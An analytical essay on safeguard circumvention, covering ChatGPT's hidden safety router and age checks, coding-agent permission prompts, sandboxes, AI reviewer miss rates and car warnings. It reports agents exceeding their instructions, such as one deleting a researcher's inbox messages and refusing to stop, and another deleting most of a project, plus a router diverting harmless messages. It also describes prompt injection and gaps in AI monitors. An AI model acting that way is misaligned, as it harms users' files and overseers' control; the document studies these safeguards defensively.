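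In late September, users noticed that some replies did not come from the model they had chosen. Some found the name of a model that OpenAI had not documented, gpt-5-chat-safety, in the technical data behind the replies. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, the pseudonymous user Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges and found that the system rerouted messages that were merely affectionate or curious about the chatbot's persona. In one comparison, the selected model answered a plain request for a summary, but the safety model answered a similar request that praised the chatbot and used its nickname.

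Lex calls this evidence "irrefutable", which is too strong. The exchanges came from a single user, and the comparison uses only one pair of messages, which may have come at different points in a conversation. The analysis shows that a warm, harmless message could set off the router, but not how often this happened to other people.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded within a day or so. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), he said that OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics", that it switched models message by message, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active when asked. The Decoder pointed out that these topics went well beyond acute distress. OpenAI had announced the rerouting weeks earlier, but a user who read the announcement would not have expected it to cover ordinary emotional conversations, and would have had to keep asking ChatGPT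 to find out when it happened.

Paying customers were especially angry. According to Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they could not turn the router off, and one complained that the menu for choosing a model was "now basically UI theater". Reactance theory predicts this anger, because OpenAI had offered these users a choice, some of them were paying for it, and they had only recently won back an older model it had withdrawn. But many experts and users welcomed the new safety features, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*.

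OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that it updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, on 3 October. OpenAI said the model now handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did, and began sending sensitive messages to it instead. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. This is good evidence that the model came closer to OpenAI's standard, but it doesn't show whether rerouted users were better off, particularly those who had never been in distress.

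The complaints continued when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its next model, GPT-5.1. The Decoder counted more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. Users said the router had reacted to venting about work and to fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons games. Some neurodivergent users who relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts said it had become less consistent and harder to use. Many asked for a way to opt out. OpenAI said it had a lot of feedback to work on. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o, the older model at the centre of the protest, from ChatGPT.

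### Secrecy, control and attachment

The protesters had at least three complaints, and each would have needed a different remedy. Visibly labeling every switch between models would have satisfied people who objected to secrecy, and those who wanted control would have needed an opt-out. People attached to GPT-4o would have wanted it back even if OpenAI had announced every switch.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o clearly played a part, and it predates the rerouting. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, one Japanese user wrote of having "cried all morning" (*The GPT-4o Shock*, 2025). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model and found signs of a relationship with it in 402 of them, or 27%. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) goes further and interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment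 rather than a rational judgement about the new model's abilities.

Attachment explains only some of the complaints. Nearly three-quarters of the posts showed none, and some users had lost a tool they had carefully fitted to their work. Others resented the loss of choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", which expresses both attachment and a wish for control. Fortune (2025) reported in August that many GPT-5 users disliked their lack of control over which model answered. Lex complained about the rerouting of messages meant for GPT-5, not GPT-4o.

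Secrecy cannot fully explain the objections either. By the time of the Reddit session, ChatGPT labeled some rerouted replies as "retried" with another model, and users still objected. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, one person complained of "undisclosed" substitution but had learned of it from a label. This person seems to have wanted to be asked first. These objections suggest that control mattered at least as much as secrecy to the people who were still complaining, though labels from the first day might have prevented some of the anger.

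In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts under the campaign's hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and likewise found a mixture of reasons, from long-term relationships with the model to doubts about whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. But people who post under a hashtag for keeping GPT-4o are bound to value it more than most users do. The Reddit commenters were unusual too, since most ChatGPT users never choose a model. None of these studies followed rerouted users to see whether they reworded their messages, left or got used to the change.

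### Age estimates and identity checks

OpenAI also tries to find out which of its users are children. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August 2026, the company moves people to a more restricted version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The software keeps looking for new signals, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months can still be moved to the restricted one. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), adults can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside company that verifies ages.

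Being mistaken for a teenager now restricts an adult more than it used to. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that teenagers would no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even without any sign of violent intent. An adult locksmith misclassified this way would have to prove their age to get an ordinary question answered.

OpenAI has promised regular safety reports from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to including error rates for age prediction. Even a fairly accurate system would restrict many adults by mistake, just as a classifier that looks for rare malicious requests flags many harmless ones. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the software identifies 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. It would put 90 teenagers and 45 adults in the restricted version, so one in three people there would be an adult.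 Appeals could reveal some of those 45 mistakes, but almost nothing about the ten teenagers the software missed, because they have no reason to complain.

Unlike checking everyone, estimating users' ages spares most adults from showing an identity document. But adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers because of how they write or behave have to disclose more about themselves, which can be risky. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age.

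Identifying teenagers protects them only if the restricted version is safer. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five areas when the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested it.

Britain has the clearest figures on how people respond to age checks, though they mainly concern websites rather than chatbots. From 25 July 2025, services there had to check users' ages before showing pornography and some other material, such as content that encourages suicide. A virtual private network (VPN) can make someone in Britain appear to be in another country, where the checks may not apply. The provider Proton VPN said that sign-ups from Britain rose by more than 1,400% within minutes of the rules taking effect. Percentages like this can be misleading because they compare an exceptional moment with a quiet one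 and omit the number of sign-ups.

The regulator, Ofcom, put daily users of VPN apps at about 650,000 before the rules took effect, more than 1.4 million at the peak in mid-August and around 900,000 in November. Two-thirds of the increase had disappeared within about three months, but 250,000 more people a day were still using VPNs than before the rules.

These figures make it very likely that the rules led many people to VPNs, but they don't establish why. Some adults will have objected to giving a pornography site their face or passport, some teenagers will have wanted what the law was meant to keep from them, and others may have read about VPNs in the news and tried one for general privacy. Only the first group was reacting to a loss of privacy, and the second was evading a restriction aimed at them, but all three look the same in a count of app users. VPN use can also rise just because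 a task is blocked. When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, with no identity check involved, Italians turned to tools for bypassing internet restrictions.

### Withholding, leaving and staying

People who know that a company might read their chats could write less, move to a chatbot without such monitoring or carry on as before. The evidence for all three responses among chatbot users is mostly anecdotal.

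Withholding is the hardest to detect, because an unsent message leaves no record. Unease after a refusal, like that described by the man who mentioned his drinking, might make people more guarded, but one man's account doesn't show how common this is. Better evidence comes from another kind of surveillance. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in June 2013. Reading about terrorism is lawful, and some of the people who stayed away probably had a legitimate need for the information. But that surveillance was by a government, and chatbot users may worry less about a company that mostly looks for threats.

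Some people say they have moved to models that run on their own computers, where no company scans the conversation. This is possible because several companies publish models that anyone can download. But people may also choose a local model because it costs less, works offline or refuses fewer requests, and download counts don't show why they chose it. Setting up a local model takes more effort than opening a rival chatbot, so the compliance budget would predict that only a minority do it.

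A user's decision to stay is just as hard to interpret. The people who protested about GPT-4o were still posting after eight months, and some must have kept using ChatGPT while they complained. Customers who care enough to stay are more likely to complain than those who leave. One user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* once triggered a red warning and, fearing a ban, typed a dramatic farewell to the chatbot. Nothing happened, and the user evidently carried on despite noticing the monitoring, and described laughing with the chatbot about the false alarm.

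A company could learn more by comparing what similar users ask before and after they see a clear notice about human review. If they asked fewer questions about health, relationships or the law afterward but just as many about cooking, the notice probably made them withhold something. Only OpenAI and its rivals have the data to make this comparison.

### Deaths and violence that followed warning signs

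The case for monitoring rests on people who died after warning signs appeared in their own or someone else's chats. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that its software had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content and that nobody had intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. Gizmodo linked the company's disclosures about monitoring that summer to coverage of violent incidents, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut. OpenAI also admitted at the time that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, when a person in trouble may need them most.

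The strongest example is a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police, because it did not see an imminent and credible plan. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that families of victims have sued the company. OpenAI set out its flexible criteria for referring users to the police in April 2026.

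These are serious harms, and a person's privacy should sometimes give way to another person's life. But in both the British Columbia case and, if the parents are right, the Californian one, the software had already detected something, so scanning more conversations would not have helped. The failure was in deciding what to do next, so these cases support more careful human judgement and a lower threshold for acting more than they support wider surveillance. A lower threshold would also send the police to more people who had only been angry, joking or writing fiction. Nobody can say whether an earlier referral would have prevented the shooting.

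Families have asked for oversight that many adults would find intrusive. Raine's parents asked the court to require ChatGPT to verify users' ages and end conversations about methods of self-harm. Regulators have mostly asked for information and procedures. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The next month, California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users.

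OpenAI has done some of what the families wanted. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that the company may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. An alert informs somebody who can help, whereas ending a chat only stops ChatGPT from contributing. The person may continue with another chatbot whose maker knows nothing about the earlier conversation.

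### Less intrusive designs

Some monitoring can work without identifying anyone. In Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, Claude summarises individual conversations, software groups similar summaries, and Claude then describes each group without personal details. The system discards groups that are too small, because describing only a handful of conversations might identify someone. Analysts can spot patterns, such as many people asking about a new scam, without reading anyone's chats.

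Aggregate analysis works well for learning how people use a chatbot and where its safeguards fail. It could also show whether jokes and role-play are triggering a router. It cannot replace police referral, because a system that hides individuals cannot be used to warn anyone about a particular person. A company could still use it for most research and have people read conversations only in suspected emergencies.

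A small classifier on the user's phone could recognise signs of distress and display a crisis number without alerting the company. This protects privacy less than it seems to when the chatbot runs on the company's servers, which receive the whole conversation anyway. It would protect privacy properly only if the chatbot also ran on the phone or the company could not read the messages. Users can also remove a safeguard more easily when it runs on their own device.

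Telling users when ChatGPT switches models is much easier. ChatGPT could display a notice that another model wrote the reply and explain why, which would respect people in distress as well as everyone else. One risk is that users would learn which messages trigger the switch and avoid them, much as Tesla drivers learned the timing of Autopilot's reminders. Another is that someone in crisis might feel singled out. Neither risk seems a good enough reason to withhold the notice, because users worked out the triggers within weeks without one and felt deceived as well. But a notice would not satisfy people who wanted an opt-out, and an opt-out would probably appeal to some of the people the switch was meant to protect.

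Limits on storage reduce what staff, courts and thieves can find later. OpenAI now keeps short factual notes about earlier conversations, which it calls safety summaries and uses only for serious safety concerns. OpenAI says it stores them for a limited time. They let ChatGPT recognise a danger that builds up over several conversations, but they also record some of the worst moments in a person's life, so it matters a great deal how long OpenAI keeps them.

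A company cannot always keep its promises to delete data. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. The order applied to new chats until that September. Governments can also demand whatever data a company still holds, and the surest protection against such demands is to store less. OpenAI (2026) says it hands over user data only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety.

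The trusted contact that OpenAI planned in April 2026 may be the most promising of these ideas for people who might harm themselves. It would give users what the 83-year-old in the Chinese housing complex wanted, a say in who hears the alarm. Because users choose the recipient in advance, reactance and contextual integrity both predict less resistance than to a call from the police. But people with nobody to name may need help the most. A trusted contact also would not work against users who intend to hurt others, since they would hardly name someone likely to stop them.

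## Programmers who switch off an AI agent's permission prompts

Programmers who work with AI agents often complain that the agent keeps stopping to ask them for permission, whereas many ChatGPT users complained about oversight they could not see.

A coding agent, such as the widely used Claude Code from Anthropic or Codex from OpenAI, is a language model with tools that let it act on a computer. To fix a bug, for example, it searches the project, edits files, runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. The agent usually has the same access to the computer as the programmer, so one wrong command can erase files or expose a password. It may misunderstand the request or do more than the programmer wanted. It may also obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page (prompt injection). A permission prompt shows the programmer what the agent is about to do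 and waits for an answer.

### Eight questions about one bug

By default, Claude Code could read files without asking but needed permission to change anything or run most commands, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Codex's default mode is looser. It lets the agent edit files and run commands inside a chosen folder, and asks when the agent needs to go beyond those limits, for instance to use the network (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026).

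Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix an online shop that shows the wrong delivery date. The table shows how both sets of rules apply to this ordinary job.

| Step | Claude Code's 2025 default | Codex's default mode |
|---|---|---|
| Search and read the code | No prompt | No prompt |
| Run the existing tests | Prompt | No prompt |
| Correct the date calculation | Prompt | No prompt |
| Write a new test | Prompt | No prompt |
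| Run the tests, one of which fails | Prompt | No prompt |
| Revise the correction | Prompt | No prompt |
| Download a missing software package | Prompt | Prompt |
| Run the tests again | Prompt | No prompt |
| Upload the change to the team's shared copy | Prompt | Prompt |

The programmer answers eight questions under the first set of rules and two under the second. Telling Claude Code not to ask again about the tests would cut the eight to six. The download and the upload carry the most risk, but under the first set of rules the programmer has to pick them out from six other requests that hardly need a decision. One of the 18 people interviewed in Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Let the Agent Do It?*, said the prompts defeat the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

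### How often programmers say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a command. About half of command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules are broad enough to allow almost any program to run.

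People also let the agent do more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between user messages, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

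OpenAI has published less about what its users approve. Trębacz and colleagues say that some users switch to a mode with no restrictions. They also say that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had rules allowing every command written in one common programming language. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted someone.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. Nearly everything the agent proposes is harmless, so an attentive programmer would also approve nearly all of it. OpenAI had a second AI model judge those 720 actions, and the model approved 713 of them, or 99%. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual actions, from which Anthropic infers that they read plans more carefully. That may be true, but programmers also have more reasons to reject a plan, since they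 can dislike one that is safe.

### Inattention or experience

To test whether people notice dangerous permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

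The testers were not working on their own projects, so they were probably more careless than programmers are with their own files. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The decline resembles the way nurses come to treat scanner alerts as equipment faults, and it is also consistent with the compliance budget. But even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can explain only part of the problem.

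Independent surveys also find inattention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was 61%. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 practitioners, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, but 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

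Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as evidence that experienced users have changed how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. The Decoder was more skeptical, noting that experienced users grant much more freedom but intervene only slightly more often. Some of the increase may not be extra supervision, because a programmer with prompts on can stop the agent by refusing a request, while one with prompts off has to interrupt it.

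Programmers interrupt agents mostly to get better code. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it elsewhere, but found none. These developers tended to review the remaining permission requests less closely, and were no more likely to use other safeguards against dangerous actions.

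These programmers may still have good reasons to check later, since mistakes in the code can be fixed at review and only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic examined on its API appeared irreversible. On these data, experience therefore better explains how they control the quality of the work, while inattention better explains how they answer the prompts.

Intervening later also depends on the agent stopping in time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction to confirm was only a request to the model, whereas a permission prompt is part of the software and blocks the action until somebody answers.

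### Lost files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not make clear what the command would do.

A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported turning off the editor's deletion protection so that the agent could clear up some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a legitimate need to delete the duplicates, but letting the agent do it meant removing the protection from every other file as well.

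The data loss was permanent in 40% of the cases where the reports showed whether the data could be recovered. People rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often switching off prompts leads to harm. If the testers were typical, a programmer who switches off the prompts loses the chance to catch about one in seven dangerous commands; a programmer who reads each command carefully loses the chance to catch far more.

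### Friction with almost no loss of privacy

A permission prompt informs the programmer about the agent without giving anyone new information about the programmer. The programmer's messages and the files the agent reads go to the AI company whether the prompts are on or off. Switching them off therefore doesn't increase privacy and may reduce it, because the agent can then open private files without asking. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of practitioners said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. The prompts also give little cause for reactance, since most programmers can change the setting whenever they like.

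Programmers who switch off permission prompts show that interruptions alone can lead many people to bypass a safeguard, including people who understand the risk. Their case cannot show how much interruptions contribute when a safeguard also exposes people's private lives. Programmers are also better than most people at finding and changing settings, so their behavior may not be typical.

### A restricted workspace

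Developers of coding agents have tried to reduce the prompts without giving up the protection. The most direct method is to confine the agent to a sandbox, a restricted workspace where the operating system blocks access to other files and to unapproved parts of the internet. The agent can then work without asking until it needs something outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%. In the OpenAI sample, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox.

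A sandbox does not judge actions, so it has no error rate in the usual sense. But it leaves the project exposed, because the agent must be able to change the files it is working on. Data the agent can read may also leak through any connection the sandbox permits. Anthropic describes a case in which files could leave through an approved address even though the sandbox was working as designed.

Sandboxes also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of this, including sandboxes that stopped tests or prevented programs from building. The agent then asks to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and enough of these requests can lead people to switch off the sandbox too. Zhong and colleagues instead built a file system that holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them. It helped agents notice and undo the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and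 it held the other changes for the user to decide on. This protects files well but cannot undo a leak, so the system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files.

### Asking only about risky actions

A second approach is to ask less often. Many agents use lists of commands that are safe to run or need approval, but a command's wording is a poor guide to its effects. A routine instruction to rebuild a program may run a harmless script in one project and a destructive one in another. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested pairs of tasks like this and found that reviewers relying on the text blocked both the dangerous command and its harmless version. A system that first ran the command in an isolated copy and observed the result blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. It was also the best at completing the dangerous tasks safely, but the trial run takes extra computing.

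People can also set rules themselves. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some had to approve each action, some had a model review the actions, and others first chose whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

Participants who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they let through about 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 40% for people who approved each action and 46% with automatic review. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved most of what they were asked about. Fewer prompts evidently do not guarantee closer attention to the ones that remain.

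### A second model as reviewer

The third replacement is to have another AI model decide whether to allow an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower check. The reviewer never sees the agent's explanations, so they cannot mislead it. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach.

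In 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Most of these false alarms cost the agent another attempt and never reach the programmer, which is a major advantage over a prompt. How many dangerous actions such reviewers miss depends heavily on the test. The last result in the table comes from an independent stress test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

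| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, early version | 52 real actions that went beyond what staff wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code, early version | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Codex | Artificial cases of an agent doing more than it should | 9.7% |
| Claude Code, 2026 update | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code, 2026 update | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% |
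| Claude Code | 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The 17% figure is the most realistic, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 81% comes from tasks designed to leave the user's permission unclear, and many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which Claude Code allows without consulting the reviewer. Codex has a similar gap, as its reviewer does not check routine actions inside the sandbox, according to OpenAI's documentation.

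In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy up a proposed change, for instance, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) finds that reviewers do better when the limits of the user's permission are spelled out. Reviewers still help little when someone has tricked the user into requesting the harmful action, because the request looks authorised. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

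Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety software flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. People who chose the reviewer may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are unusual, so the gap does not measure the reviewer's effect. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping.

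In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The default reaches people who never change their settings, but coverage would increase most if people who had been working with no checks adopted the reviewer. The software company Gusto adopted it because prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Anthropic has not published how many users who had switched off their prompts now let the second model check the agent's work.

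## How a stricter safeguard can protect less

Engineers at the software company Gusto had been bypassing permission checks entirely, so an automatic reviewer probably made them safer even if it missed some dangerous commands. A colleague who read every permission prompt carefully might have been safer keeping them. A safeguard's protection depends on both how much it catches and whether people keep using it.

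### The eight cases compared

Researchers seldom measured how much harm followed when people got around these safeguards. The "protection lost" column therefore mostly describes what stopped working.

| Safeguard | Who was protected | What was observed | Main cause of circumvention | What people did | Protection lost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home sensors | The resident | Breathing, heart rate, movement | Discomfort, and false alarms that reached the children | Unplugged or moved devices | Detection on unmonitored nights | Moderate on causes, none on harm |
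| Workplace monitoring | The employer, sometimes customers | Screens, keystrokes, conduct | Distrust, unfair treatment, sometimes a wish to cheat | Faked activity, broke other rules, used personal accounts | Small on average, but varied | Many studies, mostly surveys |
| Hospital scanners | The patient | The drug, the patient and the nurse's badge | Faulty barcodes and equipment, heavy workload | Skipped scans or scanned copies | The check itself; errors were more common with workarounds | Strong on workarounds, moderate on harm |
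| Review of insulin systems | The wearer | The device, not the wearer | A missing function | Built their own systems | Independent testing, though glucose control usually improved | Strong, but from willing users |
| Driver monitoring | The driver and other road users | Steering force, touch or gaze | Annoyance and false alarms | Nudged the wheel, switched off warnings | Attention to the road; effect on crashes unknown | Moderate |
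| Chatbot refusals | The user and other people | The text of the request | A blocked task, often harmless | Reworded requests, jailbroke, changed chatbot | Unknown | Good on attempts, weak on harm |
| Scanned or identity-checked conversations | The user and possible victims | Conversations, estimated age | Lost control, secrecy and lost privacy | Protested; some used VPNs or left | Unknown | Weak, mostly anecdotes |
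| Permission prompts for AI agents | The programmer and anyone whose data the agent can reach | The agent's actions | Interruptions | Switched prompts off or approved without reading | The chance to stop a dangerous command, about one in seven for the paid testers | Strong on behaviour, moderate on harm |

The losses are in different units, so the table can't show which safeguard lost the most. It also can't show whether a milder version of any of them would have done better, because that would require comparing two versions of the same safeguard.

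### Coverage and detection

A simple formula gives a rough measure of protection:

protection = coverage × share of dangers caught while the safeguard is on

Coverage counts only proper use, so a programmer who approves every prompt without reading it has none, although the prompts are on.

Suppose a company can sell a mild or a strict version of an alarm. The mild version catches 60% of dangers when it is on, and people leave it on in 95% of risky moments, so it stops 57% of dangers overall (0.95 × 0.60). The strict version catches 90% when it is on, but people leave it on in only 60% of risky moments, so it stops 54% (0.60 × 0.90). The strict version would do much better in a laboratory test but would protect people slightly less in practice.

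The strict version protects more than the mild one if its coverage stays above about 63%, because 57 divided by 90 is 0.633. It catches one and a half times as many dangers while it is on, so its coverage can be up to a third lower than the mild version's before it does worse. That is a large margin, so some annoyed users don't prove that a safeguard is too strict.

Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, recorded the settings of cars that owners brought in for servicing around Washington, DC. Visual speed warnings were on in 70% of cars, but only 14% of the cars that offered an audible warning had the sound on. At that rate of use, even an audible warning that prevented all dangerous speeding in cars with the sound on would stop only 14% of dangerous speeding overall. A visual warning would stop as much by preventing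 a fifth of the dangerous speeding in cars where it was on.

We don't know whether it prevents that much. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) points out that drivers can easily miss a visual-only alert, and audible ones reduce speeding. Some drivers may never have turned the sound on, which is different from rejecting it. The sound was an optional extra, so people who disliked it could keep the visual warning. Offering a strict version needn't reduce coverage if people can switch to a mild one.

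The same survey found lane-departure systems turned on in 87% of cars, compared with 51% in a survey seven years earlier. Over that time, carmakers had replaced many beeps with vibrations, moved many of the controls from a button to a settings menu, and largely replaced systems that only warn with systems that can steer the car back into its lane. Steering intervenes more than beeping does, but drivers were more likely to leave it on, so more protection doesn't have to mean more annoyance. However, some of the increase may have come from making the controls harder to find, and the two surveys covered different mixes of brands.

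A modest safeguard can prevent noticeably more harm when more people leave it on. Cox and colleagues cite estimates that cars with lane-departure warnings have 3% to 11% fewer of the crashes the warnings are meant to prevent. Those averages presumably include many cars whose drivers had switched the warnings off. If a 10% reduction came from systems that were on half the time, the same systems would prevent about 17% of such crashes if they were on 87% of the time.

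### When people switch off, and where they go

It is easy to misjudge how many emergencies a safeguard covers, because dangers aren't spread evenly over time. Suppose a resident plugs in a sensor mattress only on the one night in five when they feel ill, and half of all emergencies happen on those nights. The mattress then covers 50% of emergencies, although it is in use on only 20% of nights. If emergencies come without warning, it covers 20% of them, and the resident is unprotected on nights when nobody expects trouble.

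People may also switch a safeguard off because it keeps responding to what they do. Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*, collected data for about a year from 1,958 owners of General Motors cars. The cars recorded lane departures even when drivers had switched the warnings off. The median was 48.4 lane departures per 100 miles with the warnings off and 37.4 with them on.

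Drivers who often cross the line hear more warnings and may get tired of them and turn them off, or drivers may learn from the warnings to stay in their lane. Either way, the share of miles driven with the warnings on would overstate the share of lane departures that produced a warning. It would not necessarily overstate the share of dangerous departures that produced one, because many departures were probably harmless lane changes without a turn signal.

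The formula also counts people who abandon a safeguard as merely unprotected, but they may move to something more dangerous, such as a chatbot with no safeguards or a personal account that exposes customers' data. The next table continues the invented example by showing how many dangers would get past each version, out of 100 that people would meet with no safeguard.

| Danger after abandoning the safeguard | Mild version | Strict version |
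|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 43 | 46 |
| One and a half times as great | 45.5 | 66 |
| Two and a half times as great | 50.5 | 106 |

In the last row, the strict version leaves people worse off than no safeguard at all, assuming they would have stayed with the original product if it had no safeguard. If people move to a product with similar safeguards, the strict version loses much less than the formula suggests and can be the better choice. None of the studies of chatbot users measured how dangerous the users' alternatives were.

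### Experiments with two versions of one safeguard

Some of the best experiments concern seat belts. In a study of a gearshift interlock described by The Day, drivers with the interlock wore their belts for 89% of their travel in the second week, though some occasionally got around it. Drivers with only a reminder wore theirs for 69%. The 20-point gap exaggerates the interlock's effect, because the interlock group already had the higher rate in the first week, 85% to 77%, when both groups had the reminder.

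Kidd and Singer (2019), in *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock*, added 49 drivers to the 32 part-time belt users from that study. All 49 had recently received a ticket for not wearing a belt. They drove two cars for a week each, with different reminders or with an interlock that limited the car to 15 mph until the people in front buckled up.

| Version | Belt use relative to a brief, intermittent reminder |
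|---|---|
| Reminder lasting at least 90 seconds | 30% higher |
| Reminder that continues until the driver buckles up | 34% higher |
| Speed-limiting interlock | 33% higher |
| Gearshift interlock | 16% higher, not statistically reliable |

More people got around the speed-limiting interlock than the reminders, and the interlock did no better than a persistent chime. In IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019), Kidd explained that many people forget their belts, so a reminder is enough, while people who really dislike belts find a way around an interlock. But the persistent reminders were stricter than the brief one, and they worked much better. Extra strictness helped only up to a point, although groups of 16 or 17 drivers are too small to locate that point precisely.

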